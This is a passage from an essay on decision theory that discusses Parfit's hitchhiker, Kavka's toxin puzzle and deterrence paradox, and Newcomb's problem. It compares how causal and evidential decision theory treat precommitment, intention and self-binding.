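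Even someone who would pay without a bond might want one, because it gives the driver evidence that he will pay. Suppose he is honest but has an unreadable face, so the driver does no better than a coin toss at predicting whether he will pay. Then he does worse by being honest than he would by being dishonest, as the top row of the table shows. If the driver would be sure to pick him up on seeing a bond, his expected payoff would rise from 499,500 to 999,000, and he would be willing to pay almost half a million for the bond.

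### Gauthier's constrained maximiser and Parfit's reply

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what will get him the most, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, as long as the arrangement is fair and leaves him better off than if nobody had cooperated. With everyone else, he behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Column's conditional resolve comes close to the constrained maximiser's disposition.

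As McClennen explains, the constrained maximiser gains from the opportunities he gets, not from how he uses them. Straightforward maximisers may cooperate for much of a long series of dealings, because each expects the other to retaliate if he cheats. But they won't cooperate in a round they know is the last, whereas constrained maximisers who recognise each other will. Looking ahead, a constrained maximiser would still most like to be trusted and then cheat. He gives up this hope only because other people can see what he is like. Gauthier thought that real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly, so his argument needs accuracy thresholds like the ones above.

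Gauthier also proposed a test for dispositions, which Greene (2018) quotes with approval in *Success-First Decision Theories*. A disposition is rational if someone with it can expect his choices to bring him at least as much utility as he would get with any other disposition. Gauthier also claimed that acts that result from a rational disposition are rational. On this view, the hitchhiker acts rationally when he pays in the city, even though he would be richer if he kept the money.

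Parfit accepts that the disposition is worth having but denies that this makes the acts rational. It was rational for the man in the robbery to take the drug, and it would have been irrational to take an antidote while the robber was still in the house. Yet when he asks the robber to kill his children and gives his love for them as the reason, he is acting about as irrationally as anyone could. So it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, which Parfit calls rational irrationality. If a pill would turn the hitchhiker into someone who pays, it would be rational for him to take it in the desert and irrational to pay in the city.

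Greene takes Gauthier's side. He compares decision theorists to medical researchers, who have to decide which variable to study. His own examples are versions of Newcomb's problem, but the hitchhiker's case raises the same choice. If we take hitchhikers who have already reached the city and vary only whether they pay, those who pay end up $1,000 poorer. If we instead send people into the desert with different decision rules, those whose rule requires paying average 989,010 and the rest average 10,000.

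Greene thinks we can learn what is rational from how well different rules do. He finds it odd to treat rationality as one more handicap once we have made people equal in ability, knowledge and luck. We would expect a bad rule to do well if somebody rewarded people just for following it, but the driver cares only whether the hitchhiker pays, not why he pays or what rule he follows. Still, these results do not refute Parfit because, as Greene recognises, anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts can accept that rational people will sometimes do worse than others.

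Parfit and Gauthier both advise the hitchhiker in the desert to become someone who will pay if he can. They disagree about how he should see himself afterwards, which could make a practical difference. If somebody at the city limits offered him a free antidote to the pill, he would have every reason, by Parfit's standard, to take it. A driver who foresaw him taking it would not have stopped, so the pill must also make the hitchhiker refuse antidotes. A hitchhiker who had always agreed with Gauthier would see no reason to want the antidote.

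### A disposition that has outlived its use

Suppose the hitchhiker makes himself into someone who keeps all his promises. The driver rescues him and he pays her. Years later, he moves to a town where people can't read his character and wouldn't deal with him any differently if they could. He has promised somebody there $1,000 and, moral reasons aside, will lose nothing by breaking his word. Parfit can say that acquiring the disposition was rational but acting on it now is irrational. Gauthier seems able to agree, because the disposition no longer brings the man more than its alternatives would, so it fails the test and no longer makes his acts rational.

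But if Gauthier judges the disposition by what it will bring from now on, he has trouble justifying the original payment. By the time the hitchhiker reaches the city, the driver has already rescued him. If the hitchhiker expects never to need rescuing again, his disposition to pay no longer helps him, and paying her is no more rational than keeping the later promise. A driver who foresaw this reasoning would have left him in the desert.

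Gauthier could instead judge the disposition by its value in the desert, where it was well worth having. This makes it rational to pay the driver, but it also makes it rational to keep the pointless promise years later, if the only choice was to acquire the whole disposition or none of it. The robbery makes this harder to accept. Suppose the robber has fled but the drug will last another half hour, and the man starts throwing his furniture on the fire. Even with its side effects, taking the drug was the best thing he could have done. If that is enough to make everything he does under its influence rational, then burning the furniture is rational too.

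A defender of Gauthier could say that an act is rational only if the earlier benefit depended on the agent's being someone who would do it. The hitchhiker then acts rationally when he pays, because the driver stopped in the expectation of this payment. What the drugged man later does to his furniture fails the test, because the robber did not run away on account of it, and a drug that wore off as the robber left would have worked just as well. Keeping the promise in the new town also fails, since the driver only needed to know that the hitchhiker would pay her.

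This version handles the examples better, but Parfit's general point still holds. If the only drug available lasts too long, it is rational to take it even though it will make one do things that are irrational even by the amended standard. This version also doesn't settle whether it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay, or for someone to carry out a threat after it has failed. Parfit can grant that the rescue depended on the payment and still ask what the hitchhiker, now safe in the city, would achieve by paying.

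## The toxin puzzle: whether one can intend what one will have no reason to do

The driver who finds the hitchhiker wants her $1,000, so she cares about what he will do in the city. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who cares only about what someone intends. He shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check for the intention. If she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she can then change her mind and pour the toxin away.

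Suppose that she would give $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. Her possible results, in dollars, are then as follows.

| | She drinks | She does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to drink at midnight | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| She did not intend to | −10,000 | 0 |

By the afternoon, she will already be in one row or the other, and in either one she does $10,000 better if she doesn't drink the toxin.

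### Why resolving to drink is not enough

Suppose she is a perfect decision-maker and knows it. In the afternoon, she will know whether she has the money, and drinking the toxin won't change that. It would only make her ill, so she won't drink it. She can work this out before midnight. At midnight, she therefore expects to leave the toxin alone because she will see no point in drinking it, and someone who expects that does not intend to drink. The scanner detects no intention, so she doesn't get the money.

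If she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, Kavka points out, she does not intend to drink the toxin. At most, she intends to intend to drink it. She might instead decide to play fair and accept a day's illness in exchange for a million dollars. That would be an excellent trade, but no one is offering it, and she knows that by the afternoon drinking will gain her nothing. She can tell herself over and over that she will drink, but she will still expect not to.

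A naive chooser could win the money and stay well, just as he could get a free ride from the hitchhiker's driver, because he would sincerely expect to drink and only later change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that superstition would also make it easy for many people to intend to drink, because they would fear a jinx if they took the money and then didn't. A chooser who knows the facts and foresees her own choices can't form the intention in either way.

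Hiring someone to kill her unless she drank the toxin would solve her problem. Drinking would then be her best option in the afternoon. She would foresee that she would drink, so she could intend to, and the scanner would detect the intention. A bond like the hitchhiker's would also work, if she would forfeit more than $10,000 by not drinking. But the billionaire's contract forbids such incentives. It also forbids her from hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or making herself forget the relevant facts. The contract therefore rules out precommitment and the obvious kinds of self-modification, so she can only resolve to drink, without any such help.

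Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector instead of a perfect scanner, and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70% to 80% for both true and false statements. At 80%, she would have a 20% chance of getting the money by falsely claiming to have the intention. Someone who really had it would have an 80% chance, so being unable to form the intention would still cost her $600,000 on average.

Kavka concludes that people cannot choose their intentions as freely as they choose their acts. If an intention were a command to oneself, the woman could form it just by giving herself the command at the required time. He thinks that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, much as beliefs rest on evidence. A bribe to believe that the earth is flat gives someone a reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it. The million dollars likewise gives the woman a reason to want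 the intention, but no reason to drink the toxin.

People sometimes intend to do things for no reason, such as humming a tune on the way home. But the woman also has a strong reason not to drink, and it would be irrational to intend to do something for no reason despite a strong reason against it.

### Intending to retaliate

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, had already found a moral version of the problem. A nation believes that only a sincere threat of retaliation will keep its rival from launching a nuclear attack. It can't risk bluffing, because spies or leaks might expose the bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

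Suppose the attack would do 100 units of harm and the retaliation another 80, and that a sincere threat would cut the chance of an attack from 50% to 5%. The threat then reduces the expected harm from 50 to 9 (0.05 × 180), even if the nation is sure to retaliate when attacked. Kavka assumes that when disaster and grave injustice threaten, one ought to do whatever has the best expected results, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On this assumption, the nation's leader ought to form the intention to retaliate, even though carrying it out would be wrong.

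This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong, which Kavka finds in writers from Abelard to Kant. The principle seems obvious because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the occasion for the act never arises. The leader may strongly want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out at all.

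A rational and morally good leader still can't form the intention to retaliate. He knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, just as the woman knows that she will have no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that it would be right for the leader to try to corrupt himself, perhaps through a programme of re-education that would leave him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. He also concludes that a leader already vindictive enough to retaliate ought not to reform.

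The leader could instead give control of the weapons to a vengeful officer or to a machine that would launch them automatically. Conflict theorists had discussed both options, and Kavka adds a third, entrusting the retaliation to the leader's own future self. The machine would bind the leader by leaving him no choice, whereas the re-education would be self-modification.

The harm to others matters partly because the woman can accept a day's illness on her own behalf, but the leader can't accept death on behalf of the people he would kill. If she somehow became willing to drink, she would be at worst eccentric. If he became willing to kill, he would be a worse person and might kill millions. Kavka distinguishes this from the risk a driver takes by speeding to hospital with a patient, since the driver may kill someone by accident, while the leader risks becoming someone who will kill on purpose.

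Some critics think that the leader shouldn't try. According to Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, the most famous philosophical objection to nuclear deterrence is that no truly moral agent could understand what retaliation involves and still be prepared to carry it out. Critics who make this objection agree with Kavka about what a good person can intend, but they see it as a reason to condemn the policy. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects the argument that deterrence is wrong because the intention is wrong, although he thinks other moral arguments against deterrence are strong. If the intention is wrong only because the act would be, its critics have to explain why the millions of lives it may save count for nothing.

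In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis treats the moral and practical problems as one by supposing that the leader's aims are good and so urgent that it would be morally wrong to pursue them inefficiently. The right act is then the one that best serves his aims. Lewis sides with Kavka against David Gauthier, who had argued that if it is rational for a leader to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to carry it out.

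### Judging the plan as a whole

Gauthier later changed his mind about retaliation but not about keeping one's word. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed a new test for an agent to apply when the time comes to act on a plan. She should ask whether she will do better by carrying it out than she would have done if she had never adopted it.

The toxin plan passes Gauthier's test. In the afternoon, the woman can compare a million dollars and a day's illness with having neither, and the plan leaves her $990,000 better off, so by this test it is rational for her to drink. If she accepts the test, she can foresee at midnight that she will drink, so she can intend to drink and collect the money. The retaliation plan fails because, once the attack has come, carrying out the threat brings the total harm to 180, compared with 100 if the nation had been attacked without ever making a threat.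 A leader who follows the test won't retaliate, and if he foresees this, he can't sincerely threaten to.

The test thus distinguishes assurances from threats, which Kavka treats alike. One carries out an assurance after it has brought its benefit, but carries out a threat only after it has failed. The result can still depend on whether the plan is a single threat or a general policy. A shopkeeper who prosecutes a thief may lose more than the theft cost him, and would have been better off never threatening that thief. But if his plan is to prosecute every thief, and this deters most of them, he may still be ahead over the year.

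According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find it completely counter-intuitive that drinking the toxin could be rational, and they count this result against Gauthier and McClennen. A critic can also object that Gauthier compares drinking with never having adopted the plan, which the woman can no longer choose in the afternoon. She can then only drink the toxin or leave it, and she already has the million.

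Someone who drinks because the whole plan was profitable is therefore not a perfect decision-maker, since she passes over an option she expects to be better. But she is $990,000 richer than the perfect decision-maker, who therefore has an excellent reason to adopt Gauthier's standard before midnight, if she can. She can't adopt it merely by seeing that it would pay, for the same reason that she can't form the intention that way.

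### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman gives plans less authority than Gauthier does. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate what they do. They could not organise much if they thought everything through again at each step, so they need intentions that resist reconsideration. Whether they reconsider usually depends on habit rather than a decision, and Bratman holds that good habits of this kind can make it rational to follow through. He limits this claim to avoid the charge of "rule-worship", which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart brought against people who follow a useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would be better.

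The no-regret condition, under which Ulysses should keep to his plan, is one of the limits. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide it into two parts: if the agent sticks to her plan, she will be glad of it at the end, and if she doesn't, she will regret it. The agent who plans to wait for the larger of her two rewards meets both parts, because on day 11 she will be glad if she waited and sorry if she did not.

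The woman with the toxin meets neither condition. If she drinks it, she will be ill that evening and know that she could have been just as rich without the illness. If she doesn't drink it, she will have nothing to regret. So Bratman's planner does not drink the toxin, and since she can foresee this, she can't rationally intend to drink it.

A follower of Gauthier might reply that the woman, as she lies in bed, will be glad she is the kind of person who drinks, since otherwise she would not have the million. But that is a different choice from the one Bratman's test evaluates. His test compares drinking with not drinking, holding fixed everything that happened before the afternoon, while Gauthier's compares two whole courses of action, one of which she can no longer take.

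Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, narrows the kind of regret that matters. He thinks an agent who forms an intention aims to avoid wondering later how she could have trusted it. The woman would have good reason to wonder this if she drank the toxin, because her intention had nothing left to achieve by the afternoon.

The no-regret condition gives a perfect decision-maker no new reason to act, because she takes later regret into account only as far as she minds it now. If she minds it enough, she already prefers to keep to the plan. Otherwise, the prospect of regret won't keep her from abandoning it.

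### Declining to reopen the question

Richard Holton argues that a rational agent can keep a resolution without finding the act worthwhile when the time comes. She may decline to reopen the question, even if she would change her mind on reopening it. A man who has resolved to give up smoking can refuse a cigarette at a party without weighing the pleasure against the risk. If he weighed them with the packet in front of him, he might well decide to smoke, because temptation would probably distort his judgement.

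Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises both Holton's account and Bratman's. He asks how it can be rational to follow through on an intention that one would abandon if one reconsidered it, when it seems that rationality should be judged from the perspective of the self who acts.

People who make mistakes have a good reason to stick to an earlier decision when they expect their later judgement to be worse. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) turns Ulysses into a commuter who walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He expects to want a drink when his friends call out to him, but he doubts that his judgement will be as good then as it is now, so he decides in advance to go home. Govert den Hartogh, whose view Verbeek discusses, compares the authority of such a decision to that of a doctor's orders, which a patient follows because the doctor is better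 placed to judge.

Verbeek contrasts the commuter with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but expects his preferences to change, as he has seen happen with older boys. Mark has no reason to think that he will judge badly at sixteen, so he shouldn't bind himself now. On this account, an agent who has plenty of time and is unlikely to make a last-minute mistake doesn't need to decide in advance, and perhaps shouldn't.

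A perfect decision-maker is always in that position, because reconsidering takes her no time or effort and introduces no error. If she reconsiders in the afternoon whether to drink the toxin, she saves herself a day's illness. She has no more reason to avoid reconsidering than the grain trader has to avoid reading an accurate crop report.

The toxin case also differs from the smoker's case in a way that would matter even to someone fallible. When the smoker made his resolution, he judged that he would do better to refuse cigarettes, and he can now rely on that judgement. The woman has no such judgement in favour of drinking to rely on, because she worked out before midnight that she would do worse to drink when the afternoon came.

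Someone who already had a strong habit of never reconsidering decisions might win the million by relying on it. A perfect decision-maker can't have this habit and remain perfect, because reconsidering is itself an option, and she takes it whenever it is the best one. But she would pay almost $990,000 to acquire the habit before midnight if the contract allowed it.

Could her decision itself give her a reason to drink? Verbeek thinks decisions sometimes create reasons. In his example, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane will get it if it lands tails. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat, although she could equally well have chosen the opposite rule. But the mother already cared about fairness, and her decision settled what would be fair, whereas the woman's decision to drink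 serves nothing she will care about in the afternoon.

John Broome, whom Verbeek also discusses, holds that a decision creates no reason but does impose a requirement either to carry it out or to give it up. Even if the woman had somehow formed the intention, she could meet this requirement in the afternoon by giving it up.

### How a decision differs from a lit fuse

Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, argues that a decision does not work like a delayed mechanism, although the idea that one can settle a later act just by deciding on it suggests that it does. He imagines a philosopher who wants to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point about action. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment, hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill the ink, or simply decide to spill it.

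The pill works like a lit fuse. Once she has swallowed it, the ink will spill even if she comes to think that spilling it would be a mistake. With the killer waiting, she will choose to spill it, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the lecture. If she has only decided, she will spill the ink because she still thinks, when the time comes, that it is worth doing. (Ferrero uses "precommitment" only for devices that leave a choice, as the killer does, so he excludes Ulysses's ropes.)

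Ferrero then supposes that she can see all the relevant reasons at any time without effort. Whenever she asks herself what to do at the lecture, she gets the same answer, so her decision today plays no part in causing what she does tomorrow. She can still count on spilling the ink, and buy a spare shirt, because she expects the reasons to last and to go on appreciating them. Real people can't keep repeating all their deliberations, so they usually remember the conclusion and accept it again by default.

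A perfect decision-maker, for whom deliberation takes no time or effort, is always like this imaginary lecturer. When she decides on a later act, she expects to reach the same verdict again. She can't decide to drink the toxin because she expects to reach the opposite verdict in the afternoon. Ferrero leaves open which theory of rationality is correct. He thinks nobody can genuinely decide to drink if the reasons for drinking vanish once the money is in the bank, as standard theories imply, but that it is possible if Gauthier is right that the reasons last.

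Three people might all drink the toxin tomorrow without an enforcer, but only some of them would have changed their preferences or their way of choosing. One has a mental block that keeps her from considering not drinking it. Ferrero compares this kind of repression to brainwashing. It is an internal form of binding. Her preferences and her way of choosing have not changed, and if the block gave way, she would pour the toxin away.

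Another agent can reconsider but is not inclined to. Ferrero likens following a plan in this way to yawning, which carries on by itself unless one stops it. This agent has changed only the disposition that governs when she reconsiders, and she still prefers being well to being ill for nothing. This is at most a partial change of mind. If a bystander asked her why she was about to drink the toxin, she would think about it and put the vial down.

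The last reconsiders in the afternoon and drinks anyway. She may have adopted Gauthier's standard, or she may have become someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself, a kind of person Kavka finds strange. Someone can reach the same verdict twice without changing how she chooses, as the grain trader does because her reasons stay the same. But the woman with the toxin would once have reached a different verdict, so hers is a complete self-modification. If somebody offered at noon to restore her old way of choosing, she could consider the offer and turn it down.

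## Newcomb's problem: committing before and after the prediction

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The predictor in the problem pays for an act before it happens, based on a forecast, whereas Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention.

A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor examined her beforehand. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. She knows all this, and she knows that he is usually right. Her possible winnings, in dollars, are as follows.

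| | He forecast one box | He forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) specifies that the player gets as much time as she likes to think, but only after the predictor has examined her, made his forecast and filled the boxes. If she did her thinking earlier, it might influence the forecast, and CDT and EDT would no longer clearly disagree.

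Let R be the chance that the forecast is right, whichever choice she makes. EDT treats her choice as evidence of what he forecast:

- Take one box: R × 1,000,000
- Take both: (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

With R at 0.9, one box is worth 900,000 and both are worth 101,000, so EDT recommends taking one.

CDT starts from her present degree of belief, q, that the opaque box is full. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, so q is the same for both acts. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of q × 1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is therefore better by 1,000, whatever q is and however good the predictor is.

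Philosophers remain divided over whether to take one box or both. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% favoured both and 21.3% favoured one. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks that many people would still take one.

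Whether the theories disagree also depends on what the player knows. In a story in *The Philosopher's Paradox* (Viger, Hefer and Viger 2019), the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Neal points out that she can work out the prediction herself. Nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so the predictor will have left the opaque one empty, and her own choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

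### Binding before the examination

Now suppose that the player hears about the game a week early and can bind herself to take one box. The predictor has not examined her yet, and he forecasts bound players as accurately as free ones. If she uses CDT and stays free, she knows that she will take both boxes when the time comes. Binding herself would make him likely to forecast one box and put the million in. CDT therefore recommends binding if

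R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000

R > 0.5005

EDT uses the same calculation for the choice itself. CDT can use it a week earlier, because a commitment made then affects what the predictor will do.

| Predictor's accuracy | Bound to one box | Free, takes both | Gain from binding early | Gain from binding after he fills the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
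| 51% | 510,000 | 491,000 | 19,000 | −1,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 | 799,000 | −1,000 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 | 979,000 | −1,000 |

With a 99% accurate predictor, she would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself a week before the game. Once he has filled the boxes, she would pay up to $1,000 to get free, so the binding, like the hitchhiker's pill, has to hold against offers of release. At both times she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing, but after the boxes are filled her act can no longer affect what is in them.

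To bind herself early enough, a player must do so before the predictor gathers his evidence, which may be long before he makes his forecast. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the extreme case of a predictor who relies on the player's DNA at birth. At any time after she is born, CDT recommends taking both boxes, so binding herself to one would only lose her $1,000. The binding must also affect something the predictor looks at. Neal describes a predictor who sorts players into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and bases his forecast on what others in the player's category have done. A player who bound herself to one box would stay in the same category and lose $1,000, just as Column loses by committing in secret.

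The player may also be unsure whether the prediction has already been made. Neal thinks that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, she could not tell whether she was the real player or the simulated one. Suppose she thinks these are equally likely and cares only about how much the real player wins. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if she is the real player. It therefore gains $499,500 on average, and causal decision theory recommends it. The argument doesn't apply to a predictor who relies on DNA instead of a simulation.

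A player who uses EDT would take one box anyway, so she doesn't need to bind herself. But if both boxes are transparent, her choice can't give her new evidence about their contents, so EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*). If she foresees this, she too has a reason to bind herself before the examination. The hitchhiker is in the same position once he reaches the city, and *Rationality and Success* (Greene, 2013) classes his case as an open Newcomb problem.

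### Yudkowsky's argument from timing

Yudkowsky argues that CDT's two answers show a fault in the theory. He calls a problem time-invariant if the outcome of an act doesn't depend on when the person decided on it. Newcomb's problem seems to be time-invariant, because the predictor is equally good at forecasting players who bound themselves last week and players who decide at the boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers of both kinds average $990,000. If binding costs $500, those who bind themselves average $989,500, which is $500 less than they would get by taking one box without binding. Yudkowsky concludes that a theory is dynamically inconsistent if it advises people to pay to decide early in a time-invariant problem. McClennen's game may not be time-invariant, because Row may trust Column only if he shows her a commitment device.

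A causal theorist will reply that a player who binds herself before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box. A player who decides at the boxes to take only one receives the same million, but her decision did not put it there, and she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. The causal theorist can add that the player, unlike Ulysses, never changes her mind about which outcomes are better.

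On the definition of dynamic consistency used so far, the causal player is still inconsistent, because the policy of taking one box looks best in advance but not once the player faces the boxes. The dispute is about whether this is a fault. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz argues that it need not be, because an agent controls only her present act and should treat her later acts like someone else's. Similarly, two prisoners who inform on each other would both have done better by staying silent, but this doesn't show that either chose badly, since neither could bring about the joint result alone.

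Schwarz applies this to a version of the problem, due to Arif Ahmed, in which the opaque box may hold $100 and the transparent one is empty. After choosing, the player bets on whether the prediction was right. If she takes one box and bets that it was right, she can expect $125. If the predictor predicted one box, she would have got $175 by taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong. But she can't choose both acts at either stage. When she chooses her boxes, she knows that she will later bet that the predictor was right, and when she bets, she has already chosen her boxes. Schwarz thinks that evaluating the whole plan misdescribes her situation because it treats her as if she could choose everything at once.

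Yudkowsky admits that his argument only thinly conceals the original disagreement. Readers will find CDT inconsistent if they think a decision's timing matters only if it affects what people receive, but not if they think that what the decision brings about also matters.

### Newcomb's Soda

To make the causal theorist's excuse look less attractive, Yudkowsky constructs a case in which an evidential theorist needs a similar excuse. In Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas at random. The "chocolate soda" creates a strong but unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" creates one for vanilla. The subject then chooses an ice cream without knowing which soda she drank. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive an extra $1,000. In past trials, 90% of those who chose each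 flavor had drunk the matching soda.

When the subject has to choose, EDT values the chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and the vanilla at $101,000, because choosing chocolate would be good news about which soda she drank. But if she binds herself to a flavour before she drinks, her choice is no evidence about which soda she will get. Binding herself to chocolate is then worth $500,000, and to vanilla $501,000. If she expects to choose chocolate when left free, she will pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla. CDT recommends vanilla at both times, so a subject who follows CDT would pay nothing to bind herself.

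| | Newcomb's problem, in advance | Newcomb's problem, at the boxes | Newcomb's Soda, in advance | Newcomb's Soda, at the ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box | Both boxes | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| EDT | One box | One box | Vanilla | Chocolate |

The evidential theorist can say that choosing a flavour before drinking the soda provides different evidence from choosing it afterwards. Yudkowsky argues that if we reject this excuse because the timing doesn't change the subject's winnings, we should also reject the causal theorist's excuse that early and late decisions have different effects. A causal theorist can reply that the two excuses differ, because she thinks people should choose acts for their effects rather than for the evidence they provide.

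An evidential theorist might also question the figures. If a subject knows that she follows EDT, and that it recommends chocolate whichever soda she has drunk, then choosing chocolate tells her nothing about the soda, so she may as well choose vanilla. Yudkowsky mentions a related defence of EDT, the tickle defence, but notes that its supporters believe it would make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

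Yudkowsky put both problems, each with 90% accuracy, to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three said they would take one box, and all four settled on vanilla, although one first said chocolate. In both problems, the three one-boxers made the choice they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Neither CDT nor EDT does so in both. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the sample is small.

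Many causal theorists had treated Newcomb's problem as equivalent to medical cases in which a gene or brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares show a difference by comparing what a causal agent gains from an offer to bind herself in each case. Binding herself to take one box before the prediction raises her chance of getting the million, while binding herself not to smoke doesn't improve her chance of survival. Greene's explanation is that the lesion develops by chance, whereas the predictor acts on a prediction of what the player will do. This shows why someone might want to bind herself in only one of the cases, but a causal theorist can accept it and still take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

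### Ending up with one box without choosing it

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the problem to undergraduates. Few of those who would take one box used EDT's reasoning. The one-boxers argued instead that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor put in the million, and many agreed that this argument also applied when both boxes were transparent.

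Schwarz agrees that a player who can bind herself before the prediction should do so. But by the time she reaches the boxes, she is an automaton carrying out a plan and, like Ferrero's lecturer who has swallowed the pill, no longer decides what to do. A rational player may therefore end up with only one box, but in Schwarz's view no player can rationally decide to take only one. The value of binding shows that it is worth being unable to choose, but doesn't settle what someone who can choose should do.

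If she signed a bond like the hitchhiker's, she could still choose between taking one box and taking both. But the bond would change the payoffs, so taking one box wouldn't show what is rational in Newcomb's problem without the bond.

Causal theorists have often said that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Greene thinks the predictor, like the hitchhiker's driver, cares only about what people will do. A player who would feel very guilty about taking both boxes could rationally take one, and she would probably find the million. A player who was going to take both for a foolish reason would probably find the opaque box empty. Greene also rejects the idea that causal players do badly because they can't bind themselves. A player charming enough to talk the predictor into filling the box would also do well, but nobody would say that the predictor was punishing the others for lacking charm.

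To influence the prediction by binding herself, a player must also know about the game in advance. In the usual version of the problem, she learns of it only after the predictor has filled the boxes. Greene points out that McClennen's resolute chooser will then take both boxes, because she has made no earlier resolution to keep. To get the million, she must already have been disposed to take one box before she knew of any reason to be.

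### Spohn's defence of one-boxing

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that the agent could have been committed to taking one box all along, and that causal decision theory itself recommends taking only that box. He had favoured taking both boxes since 1976, but came to find it self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Spohn distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. Taking a box today can't influence yesterday's prediction, but a decision made early enough could cause both the prediction and the act. Under CDT, the decision's effect on the prediction then counts, so deciding to take one box has the higher expected utility.

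Spohn compares this with two stories about smoking. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, so a person with the desire may as well smoke. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks the decision to take both boxes is like this harmful desire.

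He finds the argument even more convincing for the toxin puzzle. In his sense of "decide", a woman who decides before midnight to drink the toxin refuses to reconsider and doesn't even entertain the thought of doing so. Her decision causes the scanner's reading, and the prize far outweighs the illness, so CDT recommends deciding to drink. The next day, she drinks the toxin without reconsidering.

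It is harder to see how someone could have decided early about a game she has only just heard of. Spohn answers that people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. Likewise, a player who deliberates at the boxes may discover that being rational had committed her to one box all along, and the predictor may have noticed that she was rational. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

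Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a different conclusion. The objection is especially serious for a perfect decision-maker. When she reaches the boxes, she can compare her options again, and under CDT taking both is worth $1,000 more. If she can act on this, her earlier commitment was not a decision in Spohn's sense, since he says that an agent who expects to decide again about the same act has not yet decided. If she can't act on it, she is bound, and Schwarz's description fits her better. Spohn's argument gives her a good reason to want a commitment that she will never re-examine, but, as with the toxin, she can't have one and remain a perfect decision-maker.

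### A demon who rewards two-boxers

Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending what he calls pre-emptive binding, making oneself a one-boxer in case one ever meets such a predictor. To show that this might not be worth doing, Schwarz invents Newcomb's Revenge. The player again sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, but this time a demon has predicted what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is empty if the demon predicted that she would take one box there, and holds $1,000,000 if it predicted that she would take both.

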